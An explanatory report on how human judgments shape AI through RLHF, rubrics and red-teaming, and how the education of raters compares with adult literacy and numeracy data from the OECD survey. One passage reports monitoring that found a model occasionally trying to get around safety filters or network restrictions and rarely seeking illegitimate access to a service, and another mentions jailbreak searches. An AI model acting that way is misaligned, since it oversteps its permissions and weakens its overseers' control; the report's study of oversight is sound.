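# Whose judgments train and oversee AI, compared with the literacy and numeracy of adults

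## How human judgments shape an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pre-training, by processing an enormous body of existing writing. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to reproduce whatever patterns its sources contain, including harmful and biased ones, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which people's judgments of good and bad answers change what the model tends to write. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude go through both stages.

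Far fewer people make the judgments that shape an AI system than live with the results. Some compare answers for pay. Others write rules or scoring guides, try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can fix it, or monitor the system once it is in use. These people probably read and calculate better than many of the people the system affects. Whether that matters depends a good deal on how their judgments enter the system. This process is easiest to follow in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne describes as the dominant method at present.

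### From one request to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a language model, "I owe £1,000 on a card that charges 2% interest a month. If I pay nothing, what will I owe in a year?" The model's output involves some chance, so the same request can yield several answers. Answer A gives £1,268, which is correct if there are no late fees, and explains that interest is also charged on earlier months' interest. Answer B multiplies 2% by twelve and gives the wrong total, £1,240, in one short, friendly sentence.

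A rater is a person whom the developer pays or invites to compare or score an AI system's answers. (The technical literature also uses "annotator" and "labeler".) In a comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters often mark their choice on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", though training commonly reduces the mark to A or B. The request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make one item of preference data. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the rejected one and need not be correct. If both answers got a sum wrong, a rater could still prefer one, and the record would look the same as if that answer were right.

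Raters cannot read everything a model will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with a small addition that turns its reading of an answer into a single number, the score r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 2, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same request.

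To train the reward model, a program computes a penalty for each recorded comparison, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. If many raters judged the same pair and the model fitted their choices exactly, the predicted share choosing each answer would equal the real share. The gap would be close to 1 if 73 out of 100 raters chose A. If 60 out of 100 preferred the friendly answer, B, the gap would be about 0.4 in its favour, and the answer with the wrong sum would have the higher score. The formula does not include the reasons for a choice, so raters who misjudged the arithmetic have the same effect on the penalty as raters who saw the error and cared more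 about tone.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A second penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal result of this process, which it credits to earlier work. In that result, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β sets the strength of the second penalty.

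Training can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the product, so that users almost always get the majority's answer. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and the scores reflect the raters' sixty-to-forty split for B. With β at 1, the ideal trained model writes B 60% of the time when it writes one of the two. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so B appears 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the actual percentages may differ.

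Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this equation so that the language model's own probabilities replace the reward. Their method, direct preference optimization, still trains the model on the answers that raters chose and rejected, but it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known early case of a small group's judgments shaping an AI system. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 requests. The reinforcement learning stage then used 31,000 requests with no human labels.

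Raters preferred answers from a model trained on human judgments, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most of these raters were the same contractors whose preferences the model had learned, which could have biased the result, but a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred the trained models at about the same rate. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so on more than a quarter of them a different rater would have given the opposite judgment. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

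### Other points of entry

People shape a system by writing answers as well as by choosing between them. Before any ranking, InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations, which are example answers for the system to imitate. The practice has since moved towards specialised work. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of real office and knowledge work. The same document lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the training material, so the judgments that shaped those older models may indirectly shape the new one.

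Ordinary users have more limited input. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings and whether they have opted out. Many applications also invite users to rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, or to choose between two answers. Lambert writes that it depends on the application whether such choices are used to train later models or only to compare existing ones.

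Raters also need instructions on what to look for. Lambert describes the instructions in commercial data contracts as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and their wording can change what a rater takes the job to be. Coyne contrasts asking which answer best fits company policy with asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all. A rater could reasonably answer the first question by guessing the employer's view and the second by giving their own. The developer also decides how to check raters' work and what to do when they disagree. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that managers and clients with power over the raters often choose which values to prioritise. In the card example, telling the same raters to put accuracy before tone might well have reversed the sixty-to-forty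 split.

Written rules matter even more when a model does the comparing. In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers, usually under written rules, and its verdicts replace or supplement those of human raters. Developers use AI feedback partly because human data is expensive. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as a small one, and reports that many new teams do without human data because of the cost. How the newest models divide the work between human and AI judgments is not public. AI feedback still depends on human judgment, since people wrote the rules and people's choices shaped the model that applies them, but very few people can end up exercising that judgment directly. A written document can also set the aim of post-training as a whole. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, post-training aimed at behaviour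 in line with the values in a text the company calls Claude's constitution.

Developers use scoring guides, or rubrics, which are a more detailed kind of rule, for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into four types. For the card question, giving about £1,268 might be essential, explaining interest on interest important, and brevity optional, while multiplying 2% by twelve would be a pitfall. A model then marks each new answer against these criteria, and the total score is the reward. The friendly wrong answer would therefore score lower than the correct one, even if most raters would have preferred it.

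This approach is attractive because a small amount of specialist work can guide a lot of training. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 requests, and a model did all the marking for 50 rounds of training at a cost of about $12. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell back, so the gains were small and unsteady. The experts' time is the expensive part. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites expert-written guides for medical questions as evidence that the approach can work well but has a "prohibitive cost".

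Researchers have therefore begun to let models write the guides as well. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a test of this on health questions. The researchers trained a model on 1,204 requests with machine-written guides, then graded it on 500 others against guides written by experts. At every checkpoint, it scored higher than the same model trained on guides from the strongest competing method. However, the same model did the marking in both training and the final test, so some of the gain may reflect how that model marks. In this approach, experts no longer write the criteria the model trains on, and their guides are used only to test it.

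Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, for instance by disguising a dangerous request as a harmless one, so that developers can find the fault and fix it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert staff and outside testers for this. It also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms both for adversarial testing and for choosing between answers, so the same labour market can supply red-teamers and raters. Red-teaming depends partly on imagination, because a harm that nobody on the team thinks to try will probably stay in the system unless an automated search finds it.

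### Training a system and overseeing it

Most of the work described so far is training, which shapes what a system tends to do. Oversight means noticing what the system does and correcting it. Red-teaming contributes to both, because a tester who finds a fault is overseeing the system, and fixing the fault often involves more training. Oversight continues after release. OpenAI says it runs automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use, and that when someone reports a new jailbreak, it reproduces the problem, mitigates it and tests again.

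Oversight can catch behavior that raters would almost never see when comparing answers. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. The model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, which made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. A rater who judged fifty pairs of answers a day would probably work for months without seeing one.

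The two jobs also require different things. A rater is given the question and both answers and only has to choose between them, while an overseer has to discover that something is wrong. In the card example, the overseer might be an adviser at a debt charity who notices that several clients have the same wrong figure, traces it to an assistant they all used, and reports it to someone who can change the system. Each of those steps can fail, and the last depends more on power than on skill.

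People who never use the system may also have a stake in it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. These patients see no answer to rate and may not know that a model was involved. The cardholder does see the figure of £1,240, but a cardholder who cannot do the sum cannot tell that it is £28 too low. RLHF itself does not ensure that the raters include anyone in that position, or that the raters can do the sum.

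## How well adults read and work with numbers

The best evidence on how many adults would struggle with a sum like the cardholder's comes from the Survey of Adult Skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs it about once a decade. The survey is part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, so researchers usually call it PIAAC. In the latest round, in 2022 and 2023, people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies answered questions about their lives and then worked through tasks on a tablet with an interviewer present.

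### What the survey tests

The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of a July 2026 report, defines literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts" to reach one's goals, develop one's knowledge and potential, and take part in society. It defines numeracy as "accessing, using and reasoning critically with mathematical content, information and ideas" to meet the mathematical demands of adult life. To score well, people would therefore have to find the relevant text or figure, make sense of it and decide how far to trust it, not just read a page aloud correctly or know the times tables.

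The tasks imitate everyday material such as text messages, brochures, websites and charts. None requires specialist knowledge, as the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) explains in *What PIAAC Measures*. Of the 80 literacy tasks, 30 mainly involve finding information, 35 understanding it and 15 evaluating or reflecting on it. The survey also covers adaptive problem solving, the ability to reach a goal in a changing situation without a ready method.

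### From a score to a level

Task difficulty and people's scores are measured on the same scale, from 0 to 500. A person has a 67% chance of success with a task whose difficulty equals their score. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives the example of someone who scores 300 in literacy, who has a 95% chance with a task of difficulty 250, a 67% chance at 300 and a 28% chance at 350. The 67% is a convention, and if the OECD had chosen 80%, the same tasks would be rated as more difficult and the description of what a person scoring 300 can do would be more modest.

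The OECD then divides the scale into six levels. Above the lowest level, someone at the bottom of a level succeeds with about half of that level's tasks, someone in the middle with about two thirds, and someone at the top with about 80%. A level therefore describes what people can do fairly reliably, and someone at Level 1 will still get some Level 2 tasks right. "Low" literacy or numeracy means a score at or below Level 1, or under 226. Someone who scores 225 counts as low-skilled and someone who scores 226 does not, though their abilities are practically the same.

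The table shows the average distribution across the participating OECD countries in 2023, from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The descriptions summarize those in that chapter and include some details from the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*.

| Level | Score | Adults, literacy | Adults, numeracy | Typical reading | Typical work with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
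| Below 1 | Under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | Single sentences and very short, simple passages | Adding and subtracting small whole numbers |
| 1 | 176–225 | 17.1% | 16.3% | One page, when the question points clearly to the answer | Sums of one or two steps with whole numbers or money |
| 2 | 226–275 | 31.4% | 30.6% | Longer texts and simple websites, with some distracting information | Calculations with several steps; simple claims and charts |
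| 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | 30.6% | Long or dense texts, including sources that disagree | Problems that require choosing and combining information |
| 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | 12.2% | Long, dense documents on unfamiliar subjects; subtle claims | Unfamiliar problems with several steps; rates, ratios and complex graphs |
| 5 | 376 or more | 1.1% | 1.7% | Probably weighing evidence across several dense texts (not directly tested) | Judging whether a set of data supports a claim |

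In one of the easiest reading tasks in the survey, with a difficulty of 161, people read a short text message from a bank and find how long a security code is valid. At 215, near the top of Level 1, they have to find the number of docking bases in a passage about hire bicycles that contains several other numbers. At 230, they read reviews of photo apps and choose the change that would make one review more credible. This is the easiest task in the survey that calls for evaluation. It lies just above the line for low literacy, so everyone below the line has less than a 67% chance of getting it right, although many of them can find a plainly stated fact.

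The number tasks vary just as widely. In one task below Level 1, people add up the moving boxes needed for five rooms, and in one at Level 1, they add up the distances for a three-day bicycle tour. In a Level 3 task, they use a table of visitor numbers to decide when extra staff would do most to shorten the queues at a zoo. In a Level 4 task, they work out how long it would take for an electric car's lower running costs to make up for its higher price.

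None of these tasks matches the credit card question. Level 2 tasks take two or more steps with whole numbers, common decimals and percentages, while Level 3 tasks involve patterns and proportions, according to *Description of Proficiency Levels in Literacy and Numeracy*, a summary from Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning. Applying 2% twelve times to a growing debt is probably a Level 3 task or harder. If so, more than half of adults in these countries would have less than a 50% chance of working out the answer themselves, though recognising the better of two answers is a different task.

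### How many adults have low skills

Estimates of the share of adults with low skills range from 18% to 31%, depending on the definition. In 2023, 26% of adults had low literacy, 25% had low numeracy, and 31% had at least one of the two. The 31% figure is the source of the common claim that "one in three" adults has low skills. The 18% figure, from the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*, includes only adults who scored low in all three of literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving.

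Low literacy affects 26% of adults and low numeracy 25%, while 31% have at least one of the two. About 20% therefore have both (26 + 25 − 31), about 6% have low literacy alone, and about 5% have low numeracy alone. So about two thirds of the adults in the 31% have difficulty with both, as the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* also reports.

The OECD chose the 31% measure for its 2026 report because adults need both skills in daily life, and counting only people weak in both would miss many who face barriers. The separate figures for literacy and numeracy seem more useful for assessing who can judge AI answers, because someone with low numeracy may still read a tenancy agreement carefully and judge an AI system's summary of it well.

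According to the OECD, most adults with low literacy in this sense can understand basic sentences, but reading takes them effort, which affects their confidence and how much they read. A long answer from an AI system may therefore put them off even when they could understand each sentence.

About three of the 31 percentage points come from people who took no test, whose skills the OECD estimated from facts such as their education and country of birth. Roughly half of this group did not know the survey language well enough for the main interview, and the rest completed the interview but not the test. Even if all these estimates were wrong, about 28% of adults would have low skills according to their test results.

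### Differences between countries

Countries differ so much that an international average is a poor guide to any one of them. The table gives the share of adults with low literacy or low numeracy in some of the participating countries.

| Country | Low in either skill | Average literacy score | Average numeracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13% | 289 | 291 |
| England | 24% | 272 | 268 |
| OECD average | 31% | 260 | 263 |
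| Singapore | 32% | 255 | 274 |
| United States | 37% | 258 | 249 |
| Chile | 61% | 218 | 214 |

The average literacy score in the United States is close to the OECD average, but a larger share of American adults have low skills, so a developer who knew only the average would underestimate how many struggle. Americans' numeracy is weaker, and their scores are unusually spread out. In literacy, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is over 160 points, compared with an OECD average of 140.

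England and the United States have more adults with low numeracy than with low literacy, while Singapore has more with low literacy. More than a quarter of Singapore's low-skilled adults score low only in literacy, and the OECD suspects that a large part of the reason is that they took the test in English.

### Change over a decade

In the raw figures, the share of adults with low literacy or numeracy rose over the past decade in 11 of the 27 countries and economies that took part in both rounds of the survey. It fell only in Denmark and Finland. These counts include only statistically significant changes.

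Populations also changed between the rounds, with more older people and more people born abroad. Both groups tend to score lower. The OECD therefore recalculated the 2023 results as if each country still had its earlier mix of ages, genders and migration backgrounds. Suppose, for example, that the share of adults with low skills falls from 20% to 18% among younger people and from 40% to 38% among older people, while the share of older people in the population rises from 20% to 35%. The overall share of adults with low skills then rises from 24% to 25%, although both age groups improved. With the old mix of ages, it would have fallen to 22%.

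Real countries show the same effect. After the adjustment, the share of adults with low skills shows a significant fall in seven countries: Canada, Chile, Denmark, England, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Austria's rise shrinks from about ten percentage points to about six. The adjustment makes little difference in Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic, so adults there seem to have scored worse than earlier adults of similar age and background. The adjusted figures are better for judging whether skills are improving among comparable people, but the raw figures are better for estimating how many people would now have trouble with a written answer from an AI system, even where ageing explains part of the rise.

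Average literacy scores fell significantly in 11 countries and economies and rose in two, while average numeracy scores fell in seven and rose in eight, according to the OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*. Much of the fall in literacy was among the lowest-scoring adults, which widened the gap between the top and bottom tenths in 17 countries and economies. NBC Philadelphia reported that the share of US adults with low literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Peggy Carr, who then led the NCES, described a "dwindling middle" in American skills.

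Small changes between the two rounds are somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of people in the earlier round took the test on paper, while everyone in 2023 used a tablet. The updated tasks also put more weight on digital texts. The OECD reused many of the old tasks to link the rounds and allowed for extra error in the comparison. The rounds were six to eleven years apart, depending on the country, so the OECD's main comparison gives no average change across countries.

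### People the survey misses

PIAAC measures how well people read in the language of the test, which is usually a national language. The OECD gives the example of a British citizen in France who reads English very well but scores poorly in French. Among the people the OECD could not interview in the survey language, nine in ten were born abroad and 31% had some education beyond secondary school. Many such people could probably judge an AI system's answer quite well in their own language, but the survey cannot identify them.

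The survey also leaves out everyone over 65. Adults aged 55 to 65 score lower on average than younger adults, so including older people would probably raise the share with low skills. This matters for AI systems that older people use, or that doctors and public offices use to make decisions about them.

Most of the world is outside the survey as well. The 2023 round included no low-income countries and no countries in Africa or South Asia. The usual global figure comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. It counted 739 million adults and young people without basic literacy skills in 2024, two thirds of them women, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. The adult literacy rate was 88%, up from 86% in 2015. The United Nations Development Programme still used the 739 million figure in September 2026, in *The words that change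 lives*. If those 739 million people are the remaining 12%, the world has about 6.2 billion adults, and the 673 million whom PIAAC represents are about one in nine of them.

UNESCO's standard is much lower than PIAAC's. Its literacy rate is the share of people who report that they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026). Most adults below Level 1 in PIAAC can understand a simple sentence, so UNESCO would probably count many of them as literate. UNESCO's 88% literacy rate therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the world's adults could read and assess a typical answer from an AI system. A test like PIAAC would probably find far more than 739 million people with low literacy, but the number is hard to estimate without comparable results from poorer countries.

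### Literacy and other kinds of ability

Schooling is an imperfect substitute for a literacy test. According to the OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, adults with the same qualifications can have very different skills, depending on the quality of their schools and how much they have read since. Even among adults with a university or other tertiary qualification, 13% do not reach Level 2 in literacy. Some people with little schooling become strong readers through work or informal learning.

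A low score is also weak evidence about intelligence. People may score poorly because they are still learning the language or because their jobs give them little practice in reading. The test deliberately leaves out specialist knowledge, so a high score does not show that someone is an expert. If bad advice about sheep were read aloud, a farmer with low literacy might spot the mistake when a literature graduate would accept it.

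"AI literacy" is different from ordinary literacy and numeracy. In June 2026 the OECD published a school framework that defines it as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that enable learners to understand how AI systems work, evaluate their outputs critically and use them responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* (2026). Ordinary literacy helps with this, since most AI answers come as text. But a fluent reader may not know that a chatbot can invent a source, and may be less likely to check its answers than a slow reader who has learned from experience to do so.

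### Trust and political voice

Correcting an AI system usually depends on someone complaining, and people have less reason to complain if they expect to be ignored. PIAAC includes a related question about whether people like the respondent have a say in what the government does. The OECD counts an answer of 7 or more out of 10 as high political efficacy. Only 16% of adults with low skills gave such an answer, compared with 18% of adults with medium skills (Level 2 or 3 in both literacy and numeracy). Better reading skills alone would therefore probably do little to make people feel heard.

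These averages combine countries with different results. In 11 countries, adults with low skills were significantly less likely than those with medium skills to report high political efficacy, while in Israel and Poland they were more likely to. The OECD suggests that people of all skill levels may feel they have influence where institutions are responsive, and that some adults with low skills may be less able to tell how well politics represents them. The survey data cannot show whether either explanation is correct. The second is somewhat suspect because it counts confidence as a mistake mainly when less skilled people express it.

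Trust in other people has a clearer link with skills. About 25% of adults with low skills have a high level of trust, compared with 35% of those with medium skills. After adjustment for age, gender and migration background, the gap is 26 percentage points in Denmark, but there is no significant gap in Japan, Korea, Poland or the Slovak Republic. The survey cannot establish whether low skills cause low trust or the reverse. Adults with low skills are also less likely to volunteer (23% against 33%), so a developer or public body that relies on whoever comes forward to judge an AI system will probably hear from too few adults with low skills.

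## Who the raters, red-teamers and rule-writers are

The Survey of Adult Skills tested people in 31 countries and economies. Public information about the people who shape AI systems covers only about a dozen groups, most of which worked on models that developers have long since replaced. Developers usually gathered this information through a short voluntary survey. In every group whose schooling is public, more than half had a degree, and hardly anyone reported leaving school early.

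### How developers chose early raters

OpenAI found the contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data. In a four-part screening, candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several answers to the same request, wrote answers to sensitive requests, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt they could recognise sensitive speech. On the first two parts, OpenAI measured how often a candidate agreed with its researchers. It looked for about 75% agreement there and about six points out of seven on the written answers, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective.

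A candidate who read well could therefore fail by disagreeing with the researchers about what is offensive. The contractors later agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but this is less impressive given that OpenAI had picked people who already agreed with the same researchers. The fourth part of the screening sought variety instead. OpenAI wanted a team that could together recognise sensitive content in many areas, but it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which areas they could cover.

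Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered OpenAI's anonymous survey about themselves. Two (10.5%) had only a high-school education, ten (52.6%) had an undergraduate degree and seven (36.8%) had a master's. About three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, ahead of Americans at 17%. Nearly all the requests were in English, so many contractors were probably judging answers in a second language. With so few respondents, one more person without a degree would have raised the share without one by about five percentage points, and contractors who felt awkward about their schooling may have been less likely to reply.

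According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, Anthropic's 2022 raters were mainly US workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The company took workers who held the site's "master" qualification, screened for those "who were most prolific", and did not filter them by agreement. It later added workers from Upwork. Choosing by output leaves more room for differences of opinion than OpenAI's screening did, though a person who finds reading slow is unlikely to be among the most prolific.

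*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives the best side-by-side view of these early groups, comparing their published figures with its own. Its Anthropic figures cover the 28 people who supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Five had no degree, 16 had an undergraduate degree, four had a graduate degree, and three gave another answer or none.

Google put more effort into recruiting a mixed group for LaMDA, a dialogue model. An outside vendor supplied 116 US crowdworkers, who judged whether the model's responses were safe (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Three workers judged each response. Four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning first judged 100 conversations, and Google used their verdicts to check the quality of the crowdworkers' judgments. Among the crowdworkers, 23% had finished high school or had some college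 education, 50% had a college degree (including two-year associate degrees) and 27% had a graduate or professional degree. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that the group may not fully reflect the model's users.

Meta is the only one of these developers known to have tested reading directly. People applying to write and compare answers for its 2023 model Llama 2 first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to continue and an average of 4 on the other two to pass. A second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking and writing answers, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In a third, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed if they matched the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. Finally, they responded to at least six requests, and Meta's staff marked their answers.

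An adult with low literacy, as the Survey of Adult Skills defines it, would very probably have failed the first of these tests. The third required at least 27 matches out of 31, or 87%, which looks stricter than OpenAI's 75%, although the questions differed. The tests give good reason to think that Llama 2's raters read well, but Meta's account of the process doesn't include their number, countries or schooling. For the other early groups, there is some information about education but none about reading.

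### Who attacks the systems

Red-teamers need no particular qualification, and the largest early group included many people without degrees. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 US crowdworkers who tried to make Anthropic's models behave badly. Anthropic recruited 307 on MTurk and 17 on Upwork. MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

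Of the 115 people who answered a survey, 40 (34.8%) had a high-school or partial college education, 62 (53.9%) had a college degree and 12 (10.4%) had a graduate or professional degree. About 64% had at least a college degree, roughly twice the 32.9% in the US census figures the researchers used for comparison. The paper's text gives 66%, which differs slightly from its table. Anthropic did not select these people for their schooling, so the gap probably reflects who takes paid work on such platforms.

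Even these figures may not reflect who made most of the attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not match answers to attacks or tell how many of these 50 people had degrees.

These red-teamers were also raters. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic used comparisons of this kind to train a reward model for harmlessness. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the red-teamers' own sense of it. A few dozen red-teamers probably supplied most of the judgments.

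Google's red-teamers had more schooling than its safety raters. Google had employees, volunteers and crowdworkers produce conversations for the raters to judge. Some conversations were ordinary, some were on sensitive topics, and some were meant to provoke unsafe replies. Of the people who produced them, 91% had a college or graduate degree, compared with 77% of the safety raters, and 6% had a high-school or partial college education. These figures cover all three kinds of conversation, so the people who wrote the hostile ones may have differed somewhat from the rest.

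*STAR*, a Google DeepMind project from January 2024 (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues), is the most careful published attempt to match people to the harms they look for. The researchers recruited 313 US residents, aiming for an even spread of gender and ethnicity. Of these, 225 attacked a model and 286 judged the results, so about 200 did both. Medical professionals judged the conversations about medicine, and professional fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attack aimed to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group usually judged it, because the researchers count lived experience as a form of expertise. If two judges differed widely, a third person read their reasons and gave another verdict.

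Weidinger and colleagues report the participants' ethnicity, gender, age, disability and religion in detail. Nearly a quarter were Black, and fewer than half reported having no disability. The tables even show how many had hearing difficulties, but they leave out schooling, so a reader can't tell whether any participants had left school at 16. This is still more detail than most such projects provide, as the researchers note that very few reports on red-teaming describe the people involved at all.

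Public exercises attract different people. In an open contest over three days in August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in the United States, attacked eight models from leading AI developers. Their technical skills are unlikely to resemble the general public's, whatever their formal schooling. Developers also invite specialists. Ganguli and colleagues contrast their own crowdworkers, whose expertise they did not know, with the specialists OpenAI chose by field to test its image generator DALL·E 2. More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 using expert staff, outside testers and a very large automated search, which leaves a smaller role for crowdworkers like those Anthropic used in 2022.

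### Two attempts at a broader pool

Researchers have tried to widen the range of raters in two large projects, PRISM and Community Alignment. Researchers can aim for a representative pool, which matches a population in stated respects such as age and gender, or a diverse one, which only has to contain a wide range of people. Even a pool that matches the census exactly on age, gender and ethnicity can consist mostly of graduates.

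PRISM had 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries and living in 38. They first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave, and wrote a short set of instructions in their own words as part of it. Most of them then held six written conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the first message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

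Kirk and colleagues wanted people's own opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what a good answer was. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, had selected raters for agreement with their staff. Kirk and colleagues also linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see whether, say, participants without a degree preferred different answers. This is impossible with Anthropic's survey because it was anonymous.

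Although the study covered many countries, all the participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research. They were paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer, because the task didn't work on phones. The British and American samples matched census data on age, ethnicity and gender, with some skew, but not on education. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each region similar weight.

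This group had a broader mix of schooling than most earlier groups but was still well educated. About 59% had a university degree, and another 16% had attended university without finishing. Only 43 of the 1,500, or about 3%, had not completed secondary school. Some 59% described themselves as native English speakers and 27% as fluent. Another 42 people called their English intermediate and seven called it basic, which suggests that the fluency filter relied on people's own judgment and let through some who weren't fluent.

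The task also favoured confident readers. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words, but the average was 89, so a participant who received four answers had about 350 words to read before finishing the first set of ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM still reflects the "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker", since its participants are all active internet users who chose to do this kind of work.

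Community Alignment is larger than PRISM and much less dependent on English. The dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters were trained and took attention tests. They explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, and human reviewers audited the explanations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, so researchers can see how opinions divide over the same answers. PRISM cannot show this as directly, because its participants wrote their own messages.

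The main innovation was in the answers that raters saw. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about the death of a relative, and some raters would want a reply that draws on religious faith. If all four answers are secular, those raters will pick the best secular one, and the data will not record their real preference. Separate answers from one model, or even from several, tend to express similar values, so Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write a set of answers that represented diverse values. For the opening request, they also included one ordinary answer from the model.

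The raters came through a data-labelling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. From this pool, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They avoid calling it representative because it is not matched on education or region.

For a separate survey in the same project, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the five countries, to match the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person chose between four short answers to 20 everyday requests, and their preferences varied far more than the answers that 21 leading models gave. Zhang and colleagues got their training data from a different pool of raters, whose schooling was not matched to the population. Even the survey required people to read some 80 answers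 of two or three sentences, which may have put off some adults with low literacy at every level of schooling.

### The pools side by side

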